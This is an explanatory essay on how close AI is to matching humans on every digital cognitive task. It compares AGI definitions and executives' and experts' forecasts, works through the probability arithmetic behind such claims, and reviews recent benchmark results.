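# How close is AI that matches humans on every cognitive digital task? The claim of imminence and the evidence

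## What is being claimed, and by whom?

General AI, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a hypothetical form of AI that matches humans on all the cognitive tasks people do through a computer. These include programming, research, bookkeeping, phone calls and video meetings, but not manual work. The claim of imminence comes from the heads of several leading AI companies, who in late 2026 expect general AI, or something they call by the same name, within about three years. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 put a comparable milestone at 2050. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same term for different things.

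The systems behind the claim are mostly language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and gain much knowledge and skill by doing so. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, and also with better algorithms. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes scaling as training with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This is easiest where attempts can be scored reliably with little effort, as with code that can be checked with tests.

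Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to pursue a task over many steps. For example, it might read a bug report, change the code, run the tests and try again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, Benaich (2026) counts three companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to last for years. This is one reason people argue about general AI rather than cite a benchmark score.

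### A forecast is a spread of probability

A person who names a single year is usually simplifying a forecast spread over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% evenly over the forty years from 2031 to 2070. The most likely single year is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative chance passes one half, is 2030. The mean, the average of all the years weighted by their probability, is 2038, because the long tail of late dates makes it later.

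All three numbers accurately summarize the same opinion, and a journalist could report any of them. If asked whether general AI is imminent, the forecaster would have to say that it has a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, which is neither yes nor no. If the forecaster thinks general AI may never arrive, there is no mean arrival date, but there is still a median as long as the probability of "never" is less than half.

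### What a usable claim contains

*OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, says the newsletter normally avoids AGI dates because such talk is "so ill defined and unaccountable". A claim needs a definition, a date, a probability and a condition if its author is to be held to it later.

Unless a claim defines general AI, both sides can say the same system proves them right. It also needs a date, or it can never be proved wrong. The probability matters because forecasters at 55% and 95% will both say they expect general AI by 2028, but if it hasn't arrived by then, only the one at 95% has much to explain. Speakers most often leave out the condition. A typical one is "no deliberate slowdown". If governments then do slow AI down, the forecast no longer applies, and its author was neither right nor wrong. Such conditions are reasonable, but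 adding them after the date has passed is cheating.

Nathan Benaich, the investor who writes the State of AI Report, released the 2026 edition on 8 October with nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI, which makes it much harder to check than other predictions on the list, such as that a US state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents, or that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research on equal time and compute.

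Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how Benaich can score that last line a year from now. Benaich marked two of his ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His stated rule is to grade a prediction with several requirements on all of them, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" specifies no requirements. Its date is also slightly ambiguous, because the twelve-month prediction period ends in October 2027, before the end of the year.

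### Existing, being on sale, changing the economy

People also misunderstand one another because some mean the point when a system exists in a laboratory, others when it is on sale, and others when it has changed the economy. The first and last might be years apart.

An AI model can go from the laboratory to the market quickly. Latent Space reported that in late August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the company's unreleased Astra model as the "automated AI research intern" it had been aiming for. Less than two weeks later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But the public never sees all of a company's models. In the same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were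 coming soon. Company leaders base their opinions on systems that outsiders cannot try, so those opinions are better informed but harder to check.

AI takes longer to change the economy than to sell. The November edition of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI found that the technology was in mainstream use but "not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Investors moved before the returns arrived, and the chip maker Nvidia alone drove over 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even a superintelligent AI would meet bottlenecks in the physical world (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

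Some definitions of AGI require the last event as well as the first. METR lists two, one requiring $100 billion in profits and the other 10% growth in world GDP. Under either definition, a system could do every digital task for years before it counted as AGI. The definition of general AI used here requires only the first event, that a system able to do the work exists.

### Who says what

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (October 2026), puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year Hassabis expected it in three to five years, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of AI news linked to past predictions, links to a 2025 forecast in which he said five to ten. His forecast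 has therefore moved from 2030–2035 to 2029–2031 to 2028–2029, so the expected date itself has moved earlier. Other outlets cite different earlier figures, and Kanchwala calls the exact path disputed. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that the company said in September that AGI is close and opened an institute to study what comes after it.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is the only one of these leaders to give a probability. For years he gave roughly even odds of reaching AGI by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%, according to the news site Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg and Hassabis do not necessarily disagree, because Legg's "minimal AGI" requires roughly the cognitive range of an ordinary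 person, while Hassabis wants a system that could have worked out general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911.

Amodei's date has barely moved. Kanchwala notes that at Davos in January 2025 he predicted AI would beat nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, which points to 2027 or early 2028. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that if the scaling laws (the observed pattern that capability rises predictably with computing power) hold for "only a year or two longer", the world is likely to get what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This claim is nearly complete, since it gives a date, a rough probability and an explicit condition, but the definition of powerful AI is in an earlier essay. His January essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), also treats the arrival as close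 but is mainly about how to survive it.

Amodei has since called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, from September. If the industry took his advice, AI would miss his forecast date. In early November, Anthropic warned that it was "very close" to AI that can improve itself, according to a TechCrunch headline logged by AI Forecast Ledger. Self-improving AI is a different milestone from general AI, and "very close" doesn't specify a date.

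Altman's position is harder to establish because he speaks often and changes the milestone. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things "that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). His latest forecast with a date is far bolder. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in August. Latent Space summarised Altman's estimate in that piece as OpenAI declaring by December 2026 that it has achieved AGI internally. He is forecasting a declaration by his own company about a system in its own laboratory, which outsiders may be unable to test. On 6 December he said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold and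 no set date.

OpenAI also aims to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. Pachocki's description of Astra in August amounts to a claim that the company met the first goal on time. A goal is a weaker claim than a forecast, since a company may set one it expects to miss. An autonomous AI researcher would also not necessarily be able to do an accountant's or a negotiator's job.

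The table compares the statements, with a dash where the reported statement lacks the part. The last row comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their milestone is AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work and, as Lee reports, costs at most five times as much as a person. Their median forecast assumes that this milestone arrives this century.

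| Who, and when | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, August 2026 | AGI inside OpenAI, by its own declaration | By December 2026 | – | – | Latent Space |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", no definition | 2027 | – | – | State of AI Report |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Over 50%; provisionally 65% | – | Digg |
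| Dario Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | About mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely" | Scaling laws continue | Amodei |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | – (a goal) | – | Tech Newsday |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | – | – | Kanchwala |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Better than top-tenth professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | Median answer | It arrives this century | Forecasting Research Institute; Lee |

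### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

Everyone who talks about this in public has a stake in it. The belief that general AI is near helps companies raise money, hire and sell. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman promised at Amazon's cloud conference in early December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The audience was full of customers. Benaich discloses that he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

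Bold claims also carry risks for the people who make them, since missed dates damage a reputation and frightening ones attract regulators. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, from October, mentions that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers, including OpenAI. Altman used his December podcast to ask for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, which would bind his own company. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei accuses the industry of having "lied" about the risks. These would be odd things to say if the only aim were to sell. A cynic will answer that strict rules suit the companies already in front, and can point to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reports an outside estimate that Anthropic is developing its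 systems twice as quickly as last year. A company that speeds up while its chief executive asks for a slowdown is either insincere or caught in a race, and we cannot tell which from the speeches alone.

Sceptics have stakes of their own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has built much of his public standing on doubting the industry. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He deserves credit for keeping score. But anyone who predicts each year that AGI will not arrive will be right until the year it does, so a good record is easy to earn and is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If he is wrong, the people who relied on him will have had less time to prepare.

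A speaker's motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of general AI by the end of 2029 at 30%, and thinks an executive would proclaim it imminent with 90% probability if it were coming by then and 60% probability if it were not. Hearing the proclamation should raise the listener's estimate to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%. If the executive would say the same thing either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall below 30% only if executives are more likely to talk like this when general AI is far off than when it is near. That could happen, since a company short of cash might do it, but the listener would need separate evidence for it. The same calculation applies to a critic whose readers expect doubt.

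The forecasters' agreement adds little support to their claim. Kanchwala remarks that agreement on a number does not prove it right. These four men work at three companies, watch one another's results and compete for the same investors, so their forecasts carry less weight together than four independent ones would.

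## What would an AI have to do to meet the definition?

To count as general AI, a system would have to be able to take over any job that a person can do entirely from home, receiving and sending everything through a computer.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, turns this picture into a test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). An AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with a browser and Zoom, and a judge plans several days of work for them. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge keeps the task secret beforehand, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test they can see in advance. Each run covers only one job, so an AI that passes as a call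 centre operator could still fail as an accountant. Showing that a system is general would take many judges setting very different jobs.

### What counts as a digital task

Digital tasks include much more than office paperwork. A therapist who sees patients by video does digital work, as do a film editor, a chess coach and a manager whose staff live in four countries. So the AI must be able to calm an angry customer and notice when a colleague on a call has stopped listening. It must also be able to work on one project for months, since METR includes "complex, months-long projects" in its own definition of AGI and many remote jobs consist of little else. Drone piloting is a borderline case. It is literally digital, since the pilot works entirely through a screen and a controller, but its purpose is to move an object through the air. Few jobs are like this, so how one classifies them makes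 little difference.

The definition leaves out manual work, adoption by firms and consciousness. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a widely used paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, sets the same limits. It argues that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. It also favors measuring what a system could do, whether or not anyone lets it. For example, an AI that could carry out a company's whole audit would meet the standard even if the law required a human to sign it.

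### An AI accountant's first year

AGI usually means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition leaves open which tasks and which people. It also leaves open how reliably the machine must do the tasks, at what cost and speed, and whether it must learn a new job from experience.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI for a year in a job with fifty kinds of task. On 46 of them, the AI's typical work is at least as good as the median accountant's, and on 30 of those it is better than that of nine in ten accountants. On the other four, which include questioning a client who is hiding something, its work is plainly worse than the median accountant's. The AI costs three times as much as an accountant. At the end of the year, its only information about the firm is what colleagues have typed into its instructions. The numbers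 are invented, but it is easy to imagine a system roughly like this. Would it match a human accountant?

Whether the AI matches a human accountant depends on which accountant. It matches the median one on 92% of the job and the 90th-percentile one on only 60%, and it may not match the best accountant in the country on anything. Morris and colleagues built a scale from such comparisons. A "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They compare the AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English essays would exclude people who cannot read English.

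The choice of comparison group can matter more than the percentile. If one adult in a hundred is an accountant, and every accountant is better at accounting than everyone else, the median accountant is at about the 99.5th percentile of all adults. An AI could then beat 99% of adults at accounting and still be no better than the worst accountant. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults. That makes sense for the abilities it covers, such as attention and memory, which nearly everyone has. But it would be far too easy a standard for a profession, so for digital tasks AI has to be compared with people who do the job.

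The firm might also ask how much of the job the AI must master. An AI that can do 46 of the job's 50 tasks would meet a 90% threshold but not a requirement to do them all. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and we still call people generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the single threshold with five degrees of generality. They object that the DeepMind scale treats a system as either narrow or general.

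Whether an AI meets a percentage threshold, such as 90%, can also depend on whether the threshold counts tasks, hours or value. The four tasks that the AI cannot do might take up 2% of an accountant's hours or 30%. They might also be the ones that expose the firm to a lawsuit, in which case the firm has to keep a human accountant and has not really replaced anyone.

The AI would also have to be about as reliable as people are over a whole job. Suppose that closing the month's accounts takes fifty steps, and that the AI makes an uncorrected mistake in one step out of 100, while its human colleagues make one in 500. The difference is hard to see on a single step, where the AI is right 99% of the time and the humans 99.8%. But if the mistakes are independent, the AI finishes the whole job without an error in about 61% of months, and the humans in about 90%. Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, which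 Morris and colleagues quote with approval, includes reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". That leaves room for some mistakes, since accountants make them too. But a good accountant who is unsure about an entry asks someone, and Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that general AI needs. If the AI flagged its doubtful entries, a colleague could check only those.

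Speed is part of many tasks. An AI that takes forty minutes to answer a client's question in a meeting has failed at the task, however good the answer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities, and speed is one of them. Cost is not part of the task, and the digital-task definition doesn't mention it. An AI that did an accountant's work for three times an accountant's pay would still count as able to do the job, though it wouldn't be a sensible hire. But it would be odd to ignore cost altogether, because a developer with no budget limit could have the AI attempt every task a thousand times and choose the best result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical critique of such definitions, argues that "human-level" has no exact meaning, partly because the definitions set no budget.

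The AI accountant falls furthest short in learning. A person who joins in January has to ask where the files are, but by December she knows which client always sends receipts late, why one of the partners distrusts a certain supplier and how last year's tax dispute ended. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential, since no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises an older argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that reflects the same concern. Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues test learning directly. One of their sample requests is to format a balance sheet according to a standard that the user discussed with the AI earlier in the week.

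Some definitions require less. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a very capable AI as one that can automate nearly all the remote research work in a company "after being given sufficient context". Under that wording, someone else may supply the context the accountant would have picked up on her own. But "all digital tasks" effectively includes learning, because working at a firm for a year is itself a digital task, and a worker who needs the same briefing every morning does it badly.

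The definitions conflict on how an AI must retain what it learns. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues judge what an AI can do and ignore how it does it, which would allow such workarounds. Under that rule, an AI has learned the job if it keeps good notes, reads them each morning and does December's accounts as well as an experienced human would. If the workaround breaks down as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the AI will do those accounts badly, so a year-long test would settle whether the workaround is good enough without anyone having to decide what counts as memory.

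### The arithmetic of "all"

Meeting a condition on every task is much harder than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster divides digital work into 100 families of tasks and thinks that, by some date, AI has a 99% chance of reaching human level in any one of them. If the families are independent, so that success in one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of success in all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

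0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A forecaster who is almost certain about each family would therefore give the whole set only about a 37% chance. To reach 50% on the whole set, the forecaster would need to give each family 99.3%, and to reach 90% they would need to give each one 99.9%.

AI is far more likely to meet the definition if it only has to match humans in 90 of the 100 families. With the same 99% chance for each family, the chance of falling short in more than ten is less than one in a hundred million. A more pessimistic forecaster, who gives each family only a 90% chance, should give AI a 58% chance of passing the 90% rule but only about one chance in 38,000 of matching humans in all 100. Two people can therefore agree about every task and still disagree sharply about general AI if one requires all tasks and the other requires most.

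*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines "all" formally. An AI's score in a family is its worst result on any of the test batteries for that family. It must clear a separate threshold in every family to reach a given level, so strength in one family cannot make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues instead add up scores, with up to ten points for each ability and AGI at 100. The two methods agree at 100 but give different results below it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a score of 90% might have no long-term memory.

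However, the assumption of independence is false, so the true chance of meeting "all" is higher than 37% if everything else stays the same. A model that reasons better will do better at both advanced mathematics and working out what a colleague believes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found many AI capabilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in training. Similarly, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that AI researchers have made little use of this psychological research in their arguments about what "general" means.

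Correlation helps because it concentrates the failures in the same few futures. Suppose that in nine futures out of ten AI progresses strongly and each family has a 99.9% chance of being met, while in the tenth it progresses weakly and each has a 90.9% chance. Each family's average chance is still 99%, but the chance of meeting all 100 is now about 81%, because all 100 are met about nine times in ten when progress is strong and almost never when it is weak. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 99%.

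The number of families is also arbitrary. If the forecaster splits the same work into 1,000 families, keeps 99% for each and still assumes independence, the probability falls to about one in 23,000. So 37% is an illustration, not a forecast. In the real world, too, the slowest ability determines when AI meets the definition. Correlation between abilities brings that date forward only if the slowest ability rises with the rest, and it may not. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI risk, cautions that abilities may be correlated quite differently in AI than in people.

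### Seven definitions compared

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Researchers have suggested many tests, though. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

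Seven definitions recur in the debate about dates. The oldest is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which has an ordinary person's range, from "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the longest of the seven, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median date was 2050. The table compares these four with the three from Morris, Hendrycks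 and Ng, using a dash where a definition doesn't address a point.

| Definition | Compared with | How many tasks | Cost and speed | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter, 2018 (OpenAI) | Humans, not specified | Most economically valuable work | – | – |
| "Competent AGI", 2023 (Morris and colleagues) | Median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks | – | Required |
| AGI, October 2025 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Well-educated adult | All tests of ten abilities | Speed is one of the ten | Required |
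| Turing-AGI Test, January 2026 (Ng) | Skilled professional | Any remote job the judge sets | – | Required: training, then feedback |
| Minimal AGI, Shane Legg (The Decoder) | Most people | What they typically do | – | – |
| TED-AI, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Top human experts | Virtually all | – | – |
| LEAP criteria, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale; at most five times human cost | – |

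None of the seven gives an error rate, even though a firm would probably ask about reliability first. Only the LEAP criteria limit cost.

The definitions differ widely. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, place Legg's definition at about their "competent" level and OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "exceptional". So when an executive at OpenAI and a founder of DeepMind both say AGI is near, the executive may mean a system that matches a professional in the top 1%, and the founder one that matches the median professional. TED-AI sets the strictest human standard. An AI that met it would also meet nearly all the other definitions, though not necessarily the LEAP panel's conditions on price and commercial release.

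Unlike the other definitions, the one from Hendrycks and colleagues tests the mental abilities of an educated person and deliberately leaves out specialised know-how that has economic value. An AI could score 100% without having learned accountancy, or replace every accountant and still score less than 100% because it couldn't keep a musical beat, which is one of the tests. Legg's minimal AGI doesn't require accountancy either, since most people cannot do a company's accounts. Both definitions reasonably describe a mind as broad as a person's, but meeting either one would not show that an AI could do all the jobs people do through a computer.

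Even careful definitions can be inconsistent. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a lower standard, because most white-collar workers are not top experts and a firm could replace them with something merely as good as they are. A footnote to the LEAP panel's results describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the threshold in the main question is the 90th percentile. Strictly speaking, the panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it first did.

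### Is the standard too strict?

No human could meet the definition. An excellent accountant is not usually also a radiologist, a Thai translator and a games programmer. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that people are good at the tasks their surroundings and culture prepared them for, so humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality. AI's abilities are also uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. By the time its weakest ability reached a professional's level, most of the others would have passed that level long before. For its "full" AGI, which has to match top experts, *Keep the Future Human* suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know combined into one, who also speaks 100 languages and never tires. Even a system that only matched the median professional in every field would look more like a whole workforce than a person.

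All of this shows that "human-level" is a misleading name for the standard, but not that the standard is wrong. The definition compares the AI with a different person for each task. This is an unfair way to decide whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, and Hendrycks and colleagues avoid it by comparing the AI with one educated individual rather than an aggregate of everyone's knowledge. But it is the right comparison for an employer, who can hire a different specialist for each job. Once AI meets the definition, no remote job will require an ability that only humans have.

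Comparing what people and machines can *learn* also softens the objection. Nobody can do every job, but a capable person could train for any one of a great many. Morris and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". An AI that started with no knowledge of accountancy and became a decent accountant within a year, as most trainees could, would be on its way to meeting that definition.

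Lowering the standard also causes problems. Ng complains that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the claim by using a much lower standard than the public has in mind. He has seen high-school students avoid whole fields of study as a result, and chief executives plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in time.

A serious drawback of the strict standard is that AI could have major effects before meeting it. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that could attack a country's power grid, and one that could carry out all of AI research without human help. None of these would need to be able to run a therapy session or close a month's accounts. A government that waited for general AI before preparing for these systems might prepare too late.

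### Is it too loose without the physical world?

The opposite complaint is that a system that cannot make a cup of coffee should not be called general. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed roughly that test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. One of Marcus's five tasks for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. People do use a great deal of intelligence to handle physical objects, so a definition that leaves this out will be easier to meet.

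Excluding physical tasks leaves out less than it seems to, because many digital tasks require knowledge of the physical world. For example, an experienced plumber who guides a householder through a repair over a video call is doing a digital task, but she has to recognise the valve, guess what is behind the wall and foresee what will happen if the householder turns the wrong tap. Morris and colleagues accept that an AI might need a body to build up the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. If so, an AI without a body will fail at tasks like the plumber's and won't meet the definition, even without a separate requirement about robots. The definition mainly leaves out manual skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude on purpose, to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

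Including physical labour can also distort a definition. A standard based on the share of economically valuable work moves whenever the economy changes, even if machines become no more intelligent. *AGI Defined*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that agriculture made up 70% of the world's work in the early 1900s, so OpenAI's wording would have described the internal combustion engine at the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the charter says "highly autonomous" and a tractor needs a driver.

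The objection refutes a conclusion that people often draw from the definition, that general AI could do everyone's job. An AI could fully meet the digital-task definition and still be unable to do physical tasks such as changing a bandage, so it could not do a nurse's job or a roofer's. Hendrycks and colleagues keep a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

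## How close do today's systems come?

As of December 2026, no AI system meets the definition. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead that index. Both systems are better than nearly everyone at some digital tasks and worse than a competent office worker at others. They look much closer to general AI on short problems that each test a single skill than on samples of real work.

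### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. They divide each ability's ten points among smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Mathematics earns at most ten points, so improving an AI's mathematics can't make up for its forgetting everything.

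| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, and the total score rose by 30 points between them. Seven abilities accounted for the rise, and scores on the other three did not change. If the total kept rising at the same rate, AI would score 100 in early 2029, about when Demis Hassabis expects AGI. But both models scored zero on storing memories, so the same method gives no date for that ability.

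These scores are out of date. The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of late 2026 have no official score, though they would surely do better. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered GPT-5.4 in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from the first half of 2026. He expected it to improve on GPT-5 when it ran as an agent, especially at memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for general AI, because some abilities are hard to test.

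### Puzzles, easy questions and a famous proof

More recent tests cover some of the same abilities one at a time. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. It puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the model has to work out by trial and error what the rules are and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1%.

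Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra also scored 100%, but on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

The same model's scores differ by 30 points between two ways of running it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model's predecessor, already listed 99.9% on an adapted setup. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, explains that this setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps. It considers that fair if the products people buy do the same. I see no reason to disagree, because general AI would be a whole system, with whatever memory its developer gives it.

 

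Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% can't be compared directly because they come from different setups. On the standard setup, Fable is ahead. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team called Astra's result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

Models have improved as quickly at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that nobody designed as an AI test. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Models have also become competent at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, so the model is more than twice as fast but still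 fails often.

The best models are also inconsistent on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they got credit only for being right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, their average fell to 86%, so they were unreliable on about one question in seven. This inconsistency matters more at work than in an exam, because an employer needs to know which answers to check.

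Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Yet models are excellent at making images. US adults can pick out those made by models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A person who could paint a convincing photograph could easily count the objects in one, but we can infer much less about how well an AI interprets images from how well it makes them.

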